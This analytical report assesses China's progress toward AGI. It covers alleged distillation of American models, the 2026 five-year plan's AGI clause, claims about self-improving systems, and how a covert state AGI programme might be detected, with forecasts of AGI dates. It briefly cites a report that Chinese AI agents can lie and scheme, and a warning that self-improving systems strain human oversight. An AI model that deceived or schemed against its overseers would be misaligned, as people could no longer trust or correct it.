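The American chip-rental rule of November 2026 complicates the experiment, because it could lengthen the lag over the same period. But a shortage of chips would delay releases and hold back performance in every subject, while lost access to Claude should mostly hurt reasoning, coding and tool use, the skills the companies allegedly copied.

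Comparing ByteDance with the accused companies could help separate the effects of distillation from those of chip supply. ByteDance isn't one of the six companies that the agencies named, and it doesn't appear in the press accounts of Anthropic's September report. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises interviews, Hassabis called it the most capable Chinese company. It rents chips abroad like its rivals, so the rental rule affects it too. If the accused companies fell behind ByteDance after access to American technology tightened, losing distillation would be the more likely cause, whereas chip limits would better explain a slowdown at all of them. ByteDance may also have copied without anyone noticing, which would make the comparison less reliable.

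A Chinese model that beat every American one on private tests of general ability, and stayed ahead for several months, would be more direct evidence that Chinese laboratories can lead, because its developers could not have copied that level of ability from an American model. A new ability that appeared first in a Chinese model would also be direct evidence. One example is learning from experience over weeks of work, which no American system yet does well. A narrower first place, like Kimi K3's win in a web page design contest, is weaker evidence because a model trained on the outputs of several others can combine their strengths.

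A Chinese company could also settle part of the matter by training two versions of a model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and letting an outside laboratory test both. DeepSeek has already published an experiment of this kind, using outputs from its own model.

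## What China's government and companies say they are building

Whether Chinese laboratories lead or follow depends partly on what they are trying to build and how much money and computing power they get for it. China's government made its clearest statement on AGI in March 2026. Its new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, commits the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft by the state news agency Xinhua. Analysts disagree about how significant that clause is.

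### Reading plans, budgets and speeches

A five-year plan shows the government's targets and some of the tools it is likely to use, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Much of this information is in the plan's choice of verbs. These are the commitments closest to AGI in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026).

| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
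| High-performance AI chips | Develop |
| A brain-inspired general intelligence system | Build |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Study the case for building |
| Paths to AGI | Explore |

The plan uses its strongest language for chips and other goods that China has trouble buying abroad. It doesn't include AI models among the fields it names for extraordinary measures, and its frontier research entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and safety without mentioning AGI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets the plan's word "explore" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that enlarging today's models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

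Budgets are a useful check on such wording. According to ChinaTalk's staged debate from early 2025, little money was aimed at AGI. The industry ministry had made AGI a focus of one funding round, but the projects planned data centres with only 1,024 AI chips. Even if each chip matched an H100, that would be about an eightieth of the computing power at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia in August 2026. The Bank of China promised AI companies a trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

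Procurement could reveal more, because developers must order chips and buildings before they can train a very large model. In one passage, the plan supports public purchases of computing services and aims to make computing cheaper for small companies. The possible giant clusters matter more. If the study led to a tender for hundreds of thousands of chips under one operator, that would be stronger evidence of a national push than speeches are.

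Chinese executives may have reason to play up their AGI plans to investors, and officials to play down the country's ambitions abroad. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview just before the company's stock market listing. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses that statement as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington.

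Even a sincere goal of building AGI is weak evidence that a company can do it. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's destination, yet CAISI still put V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. Companies can also become more capable without aiming for AGI. Zilan Qian notes in her ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement that Chinese companies automate programming because it is useful, whatever they believe about AGI. Stated goals are mainly useful for forecasting where people will put money and chips over the next few years.

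### From a city's measures to the national plan

The national wording of 2026 closely follows the Beijing city government's call three years earlier for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The table's account of the earlier documents comes mainly from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

| Date | Document | Treatment of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan | A passing mention of mathematical models and theory for general AI |
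| April 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | Attention to its development, and to preventing risks |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | New paths to it, including embodied and brain-inspired systems |
| April 2025 | Shanghai notice | Subfields such as embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" opinions | No direct mention |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Explore paths to it |

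Trivium calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the 2017 phrase doesn't count, though Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, says the 2017 plan and the documents after it rarely mentioned general systems. The Politburo's summary made the idea respectable, and ChinaTalk, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, thought it was the first statement attributed to Xi Jinping to use the phrase.

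Provinces quickly took up the term, but often used it for ordinary industrial policy. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies to a "general AI" contest, and a similar event in Anhui attracted over 300 teams. Both were competitions for AI applications, and some of Anhui's winners could get large subsidies if they set up in the province. A count of documents containing the phrase would therefore overstate how much AGI research China was funding.

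The numerical targets concern adoption, and a province can meet them with today's models. The State Council's "AI+" opinions (2025) set out how AI should spread through the economy. The Chinese text gives a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chongqing's AI plan, issued in July 2026, repeats the 90 percent target and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry.

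### What 通用人工智能 means

Luong takes the Chinese term in official texts to mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, and not AGI in the American sense. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET disagreed in an interview with The Diplomat. They trace the term to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but worried that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI". Hannas and Chang have studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and find that they use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

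Their evidence establishes what the term can mean, but an author may still use it more loosely. A couple of months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. Party media often clarify what the leadership meant, so the Politburo probably meant systems like ChatGPT, which had been released a few months earlier.

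For the 2026 plan, AGI is the better translation. Qian points out that the next sentence uses a different term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, and treats them as a separate line of development. China also had little need to explore paths to general-purpose AI by then, because chatbots such as Doubao were already widely used. The state news agency also translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". None of this shows that the drafters had a particular threshold in mind.

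### Diffusion or a race

Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings article on China's several AI races, thinks China is making a different bet from America, with its companies competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because policy rewards it. A month before the plan, he noted in his newsletter, High Capacity, that Xi had not mentioned AGI at the Politburo's special session on AI in April 2025. Xi told the session that China must be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to CSET's translation of Xinhua's report (2025). AEI, an American think tank, likewise took the session as a sign that Chinese policymakers cared more about adopting AI in the near term than about AGI.

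According to The Wire China's article, one reason for the lack of urgency was that most influential advisers saw the current kind of AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The article's statement that AGI was not a national priority is now slightly out of date, because the five-year plan, released six months later, made exploring AGI national policy. The plan sets no date or budget for that work, however, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that the plan's focus was on broad deployment.

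The Jamestown Foundation argues the opposite, that AGI is a top priority of the party's planning. It sees deployment and frontier research as parts of one strategy, in which adoption funds the research and builds political support for it. The point about strategy is a good one, because pushing adoption doesn't mean neglecting research. But the foundation's case relies heavily on texts that don't mention AGI. It reads Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI as presupposing AGI, and it treats the "AI+" adoption targets as benchmarks for "applied AGI". On that reading, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as pursuing AGI.

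The companies state their aims much more plainly. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2025 that his laboratory had bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodal models, which also handle images and sound. Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as able to do more than 80 percent of what humans can do, and reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. By September 2025 he considered AGI a certainty and had made superintelligence the ultimate goal.

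Alibaba also committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, compared with Amazon's capital spending of $77.8 billion in 2024. Much of Alibaba's investment will serve ordinary cloud customers. Not every Chinese executive shares Wu's goal. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

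Qian's account fits the evidence best. She describes a movement that starts with scientists and companies and is gradually gaining influence among China's top leaders. In April 2025, Xi chaired a Politburo session that heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to handle physical and social situations as well as data. Parts of the 2026 plan match what leading AI scientists had already been saying. But she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who thinks China should use AI on practical development problems.

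China's treatment of open models is also evidence against a state-led race to AGI. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their best weights. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi again promoted open source and AI as a public good, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The heads of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models. However, public reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would be a stronger sign of changed priorities than another clause in a government plan.

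### Tang Jie's plan and self-improving systems

In July 2026 Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in a letter that the company would start a "Touch High" plan, which puts AGI research ahead of short-term commercial work. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training", and "extreme safety governance". Tang also singled out research into the internal logic of models' decisions.

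A company's research priorities partly reflect what it can't yet do. Long tasks were an obvious priority for Z.ai because its GLM-5.2 had stalled partway through the British institute's simulated network attack. "Fully self-training" would be a much larger step, because people still choose the data, methods and experiments behind today's models.

Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported on 2 November that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI. Tang also warned of its limits, and of new risks for human oversight when AI systems improve their own development. That month, a chip shortage threatened to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Chip shortages also limit self-improvement, because every round requires experiments that need chips.

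Other Chinese developers have made bolder claims. At a technology forum in Beijing in March, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year and said a workable path to it already existed (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Two other claims include figures that the developers reported themselves.

The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published one of them in September 2025. Its software records how AI agents use tools on real work and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute also claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, about one every half-hour. Unless many chips ran in parallel, each design can only have been tested on a small scale, and designs that do well in small tests may not improve a frontier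 model. The number of designs also matters less than whether the institute built a better system from one of them, and whether that system then found better designs.

MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. A simple formula shows how much this could speed up the company's research:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a × c)

Here c is the share of development time that went into writing code, and a is the share of that work the AI has taken over. If coding took 40 percent of the time and AI now does 80 percent of it instantly, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.5. Even an AI that wrote all the code would raise the speed-up only to about 1.7. The real figure is probably lower, since AI tends to take the easier code first and people have to check the results. For a much larger speed-up, the AI would also have to choose and interpret the experiments.

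These claims show Chinese laboratories automating parts of their own work, but not a closed loop in which each model builds a better successor that is faster at building the next. A convincing demonstration would hold staffing and computing budgets fixed over several generations of models and measure whether the pace of improvement rose.

### Robots, brains and Tong Tong

The usual inference from tests of language models holds only if China isn't reaching AGI by a route those tests would miss. The most popular alternative among Chinese researchers is embodied AI. Z.ai's Zhang describes giving hands and feet to a model that has language, vision and some understanding of the physical world. The model then repeatedly predicts what its actions will do, acts, and learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. One reason to want this, according to Wu, is that written data contains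 only what people have already expressed, while physical interaction can keep producing new information.

The commercial results are real but narrow. According to Brookings, Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding in cities around the world, delivery drones and driverless delivery vehicles are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and several firms are competing to produce thousands of humanoid robots. China's factories give it a clear advantage in making such machines cheaply. But a robotaxi that drives well can't keep accounts or load a dishwasher. Humanoids are also limited by how long they can run. UBTECH, one of the main manufacturers, has acknowledged that full-size models typically run for only two to four hours, TechNode reports.

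Learning in the physical world is slow too. Local governments in China have funded training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. A camp with 500 robots, each making one attempt a minute for ten hours a day, would make 300,000 attempts a day. That is plenty for one task, but only 300 each for 1,000 tasks. If a robot starts out succeeding once in 1,000 attempts, the camp would produce one success per task about every three days. A program can check thousands of coding attempts in the minute a robot takes to make one. Simulations help, but Qian notes they can hardly match the physical world's complexity. She expects this loop to close far more slowly than one based on software.

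The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which developed the Tong Test, is making the most explicit attempt at a separate route to AGI. Zhu Song-chun, a computer vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. He wants an agent that develops its own system of values by learning from people. According to a BIGAI brochure from July 2026, his team released the world's first "general intelligent agent" in 2024, in the form of a little girl called Tong Tong. BIGAI also says in the brochure that Tong Tong was selected as a major achievement at the Zhongguancun Forum and appeared in the Beijing government's annual work report.

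Those honours came from the institute's home city and a state-backed forum, and they don't measure ability. "General" is BIGAI's own description of Tong Tong. To show that Tong Tong is as general as a large language model, BIGAI would need results from independent tests on a broad set of tasks that both can attempt.

Brain-inspired AI has produced even less. The plan commits to building a brain-inspired general intelligence system, but lists it under brain science, next to work on treating brain diseases, and sets no measure of success. CSET's study of Wuhan describes a related bet that exposing AI to real-world problems across a city will help China move toward general AI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids, and warned that embracing AI so completely did not guarantee success.

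No system from these programmes has been shown to match the leading language models across general cognitive work, so the assumption holds for now. The embodied route also overlaps with the language-model route. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who considers embodied AI crucial, still expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered the field in China in the 1980s, describes three stages, starting with language models, then agents in virtual worlds, then robots in the physical one. If they are right, a Chinese robot with general intelligence would need a model at least as good as those already being tested, and a shortage of chips would hold it back too. American companies are working on the same combination. Google DeepMind is building world models, and Waymo and Tesla are among the leaders in self-driving cars.

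Qian suspects that each country's favourite theory of AGI reflects what it already has. Embodied AI makes China's factories count for more and its lack of chips for less, while the American idea of AI that improves itself through code does the reverse. These preferences aren't evidence for either theory. If robots turn out to need years of physical practice that no amount of computing can replace, China's manufacturing will matter much more than it does in today's comparisons of language models.

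## Whether China could have AGI in secret

Public tests don't cover any systems that Chinese companies or the Chinese state have kept private. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, thought it "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good" (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, June 2026). Kuiken pointed to DeepSeek's sudden gains, but neither man named a hidden system.

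A Chinese company might have finished a model that it will release in a few months. Companies everywhere do this, and it would make China's lag somewhat shorter than the tests suggest. A secret state programme far ahead of anything published would matter much more, because China could then have AGI while its best public models still trailed American ones.

### Models that companies hold back

American laboratories held back some of their strongest models in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview and the OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes solution.

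The usual lag compares release dates. If Chinese companies release a model C months after finishing it, and American companies wait U months, then:

lag between finished models = measured lag − C + U

| Chinese delay | American delay | Lag between finished models, if the measured lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 10 months |
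| 7 months | None | None |

Chinese companies would have to hold back their models seven months longer than American companies do just to match what the American companies have. The little evidence about their delays suggests that they are much shorter than that. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, as the American security agencies allege, it was still training the model less than seven weeks before its release. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 because it hadn't finished the model, which would be odd if it already had a better one unreleased.

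A remark by Chinese officials also fits this. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that officials from China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals. The officials wouldn't have told a diplomat about a secret model, but their figure is close to the 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 calculated from public scores, so they don't seem to have been understating Kimi K3's abilities.

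Delays before release could grow. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Z.ai postponing the launch of a powerful model to test it further, then giving ministries and state companies such as State Grid access first. If Beijing also adopted the export restrictions it is reportedly considering, foreign evaluators would have even less evidence for their guesses about C.

For now, one to four months on each side is a reasonable guess, which would put the real lag at four to ten months. Even if a company had secretly caught up, its model would be about as good as the best American ones, which still fall short of the stricter definitions of AGI.

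### What a hidden state programme would need

To have AGI by one of those definitions, a secret programme would have to surpass the best American AI systems as well as the best Chinese ones. It would need the same inputs as any other large AI project, and each of them could reveal it.

| Input or activity | What outsiders might notice | How the state might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders, customs records, chips missing from known sites | Buy smuggled chips or divert Huawei's output |
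| Power and cooling | Load on the grid, cooling towers, heat | Build underground and generate power on site |
| Researchers | Papers that stop, resignations, leaks | Recruit quietly and let staff publish on other subjects |
| Data | Purchases, or heavy traffic to American models | Collect it through ordinary companies |
| Money | Tenders, unexplained budget lines | Use classified budgets |
| Use of the system | Cyberattacks or discoveries beyond any known model | Use it rarely, or credit people with the results |

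*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden cluster could be. It starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, which the paper treats as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would be close to the size of Colossus 2. The bound may be too high, because the missing chips are unlikely to be all in one place, let alone all in China. It may also be too low, because a Chinese company could lend the state chips that it openly owns, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal how it is used. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the world's chips to particular sites, partly because it looked only for large sites.

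Size also determines what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four that drew less. A site with 10,000 chips needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place beside such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state could conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

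A government could power a large, secret AI data center without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It also estimates that computing power per watt rises by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips made three years later would need only about 32 megawatts for the same amount of computing. The site would still give off heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends infrared imaging because heat is hard to mask.

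But it would be hard to produce AGI at a site small enough to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a secret programme would have a tenth of the computing power of an American laboratory with a million. Its algorithms would have to be ten times as efficient to keep up. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the programme would need algorithms 150 times as efficient to be a year ahead. Chinese researchers might achieve a breakthrough of that size, but they would have to do so with fewer experiments than their American rivals and then keep it secret.

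China could get a hidden model more cheaply by stealing one. In testimony to the US-China Commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) described the American developers as often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and he thought China's motives for stealing AI were growing. A spy who copied a model's weights would save China the whole cost of training it, and running the model for a few government users would take far fewer chips. The copy would be as good as the American original but no better, so it would count as AGI only if the original did.

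### People, purchases and unexplained results

Researchers who stop publishing have exposed a secret programme before. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Analysts could look for the same gap in Chinese AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* surveyed Chinese and English papers from 2018 to 2022 and found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. If the scientists who wrote the best of those papers all stopped publishing at the same time, someone would probably notice. The method is weaker than it was in 1942, though, because many AI researchers now stop publishing when they join a company that keeps its methods private.

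Intelligence services have other ways to find people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists intercepted communications, interviews with researchers and those close to them, and financial records that show hiring or chip rentals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for relying on whistleblowers because staff may come forward if they are frightened of what they are building. Whistleblowing is less likely in China. The Straits Times reports that Chinese AI companies have had neither the public scrutiny nor the whistleblowing employees that American companies have. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that incidents like OpenAI's might happen in China without anyone reporting them publicly.

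China's armed forces leave public records when they buy ordinary AI. According to Taipei Times (2025), Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred tenders from the military's procurement network over six months of 2025 for a report on the use of DeepSeek by the military and police. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders but found separate evidence of military affiliates seeking Huawei chips. An army with a far better model of its own would have less need for DeepSeek, so the tenders are some evidence against a secret programme. But the units writing them might not know about such a programme, and nobody would advertise its purchases on a public website. Its suppliers are more likely to reveal it, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking at suppliers' records and social media posts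 about construction.

Unexplained results, such as a run of attacks that no known model could have carried out, would be stronger evidence than any of this. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects a spy group linked to China of installing an open-weight model on the computers of organisations it had broken into. That doesn't require a secret model, because anyone can download an open-weight one. It is also weak evidence of what else the group's sponsors have, because a state would be foolish to leave its best model on a victim's server.

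### How much finding nothing is worth

Finding no sign of a programme counts against its existence only if a real one would probably have given itself away. Suppose d is the chance that outsiders would have found a convincing sign by now if the programme existed, and ignore false alarms. Then:

odds after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − d)

A 5 percent belief that a secret AGI programme exists is odds of 1 to 19. If d, the chance of detecting such a programme, is 50 percent and none is detected, the odds fall to 1 to 38, or about 2.6 percent. The starting beliefs in the table are invented. The 10 percent chance of detection is the minimum assumed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models covert bomb programmes.

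| Chance of detection (d) | Belief that started at 5% | Belief that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, then, finding nothing hardly matters. At 90 percent it should settle the question for most purposes.

Adding up many weak signs can overstate d, the chance of detection, if the signs are treated as independent. They aren't, because a state that is good at hiding its power supply is probably good at hiding its staff as well. Suppose there are five kinds of sign, each with an even chance of coming to light. If they were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that China is so good at secrecy that each sign has only a 10 percent chance of emerging, and that otherwise each has a 67 percent chance. The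 average for each sign is still about 50 percent, but the chance of missing all five rises to about 18 percent.

A government could also detect the programme without telling the public. If American intelligence had an 80 percent chance of finding it, and officials had a 50 percent chance of revealing what they found, the public would have only a 40 percent chance of learning about it that way.

Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military complex near Beijing might be cover for an AGI data centre. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that the party would conceal any evidence. In terms of the formula, he is saying that d is low. That is a fair reason not to lower one's estimate by much, but it can't be a reason to raise it.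 The building work is also weak evidence, since Webster thinks the complex probably does serve as a hardened command centre, which would need much the same excavation.

### What governments have said

In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. The agencies would be unlikely to write this if they knew China had AGI, since a country still trying to take the lead presumably doesn't have it yet. They stated outright that no country had yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, but they made no such statement about AGI, perhaps only because a codebreaking computer is easier to define. The public assessment covers only what the agencies knew by 14 March, and they offered policymakers more information in a classified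 setting.

The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November is more recent, and none of its five findings concerns a hidden AGI programme. The chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but their example is a model with public weights. They were arguing for tougher action against Chinese AI, so they had a strong reason to mention a secret programme if they knew of one and were free to say so, though they may have done so in the classified annex.

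Independent researchers haven't found such a programme either. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that there were "no signs" of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. BIGAI, the one state-backed Beijing institute that CSET has profiled as pursuing AGI, does so openly.

### Earlier misjudgements of rivals

The fear that a rival is secretly ahead has been badly wrong before. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb partly because they thought Germany, where fission was discovered in 1938, might get there first. The German army decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies were not sure of this until late 1944, when the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit, read captured papers in Strasbourg. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American government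 AGI project include a body to track rivals' progress. The German case suggests giving that body resources early, since the Manhattan Project raced against a programme that barely existed for more than two years before the Allies found out.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris within days. AGI has no equivalent of that debris, so a government could finish and test a system indoors, and other countries might learn of it only from what the system did.

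Observers have also both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. The suggestion that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead came a week before tests showed the model well behind in cyberattacks. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 surprised observers in a field where, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, people believed the United States had an uncontested lead.

People who argue that China could be hiding something usually cite DeepSeek, which isn't a very good example because the company had published V3, the model on which it built R1, the month before it released R1. Most Western observers hadn't been paying attention, so their surprise doesn't show that a Chinese laboratory can hide a frontier model for years. It does show that they can misjudge a Chinese company badly even when the evidence is public, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates of what they would notice.

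### How strong the claim can be

If AGI requires human-level ability across the board, it is about as certain as anything in this field that no Chinese model tested by outsiders is AGI. A Chinese company is also very unlikely to have AGI that it hasn't released. It would have needed to make years of progress in secret while selling much weaker models and competing for chips.

Public evidence supports only the claim that China, including the state, very probably does not have AGI. The best reason to think so is that American companies have far more computing power and haven't clearly built AGI themselves, so the initial estimate should be low. The lack of signs lowers it further, perhaps by half if the public had an even chance of hearing about such a programme. Most of the remaining probability comes from a possible breakthrough that needs few chips, because a programme built on one would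 be the hardest to detect and the only small one likely to succeed.

Better evidence would require China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project has proposed a deal in which the United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips to sites that the other side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the proposal, say that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That seems right if progress depends mainly on computing power. But the remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is still about 300,000, nearly four times as many as Epoch AI estimates for China's largest known AI data centre.

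## Forecasts and the step from lag to date

Most estimates of when China will have AGI add two numbers, a date for the first AGI anywhere and China's lag behind the leaders:

China's date = date of the first AGI + China's lag

China's lag is better known than the date of the first AGI. Epoch AI's general index has put the lag at between four and 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Forecasts for the first AGI range from 2026 to the middle of the century, largely because forecasters define AGI differently. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

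### Dates under different definitions

The earliest date for AGI in China comes from people who think AGI already exists. If GPT-6 Astra qualified when OpenAI released it in September 2026, as Greg Brockman suggested, China would reach the same level in April 2027, assuming an average lag.

In late October 2026, the median date for the first "general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, was 8 November 2030. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists some of the criteria. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to detect that it is a machine, average at least 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, and assemble a detailed model car when given a suitable robot body and written instructions. China's lag in language models is a poor guide to when a Chinese system could assemble the car.

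The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for this milestone of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. In August the project said its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster there, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

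*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives the latest date. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

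| Definition | First AGI anywhere | China, 4 months later | China, 7 months later | China, 14 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra already qualifies | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder, a step before AGI (Kokotajlo, April) | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| General AI system (Metaculus) | November 2030 | March 2031 | June 2031 | January 2032 |
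| Better than top professionals (expert median) | 2050 | 2050 or 2051 | 2050 or 2051 | 2051 or 2052 |

In the table, changing the definition of AGI shifts China's date by about 24 years, while changing the estimate of the lag shifts it by less than one year. For someone who wants to know when China will have AGI, settling on a definition therefore helps much more than measuring the lag better.

The 2050 figure also leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree this century. Experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for that assumption gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the date with even odds is closer to 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. The superforecasters, people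 with a strong record of predicting events, gave a conditional median of 2047.

### How firm the dates are

Metaculus has a second question with a lower bar, about a "weakly general" system. The October 2025 row below comes from that question's page, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which listed both medians.

| When users gave the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
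|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

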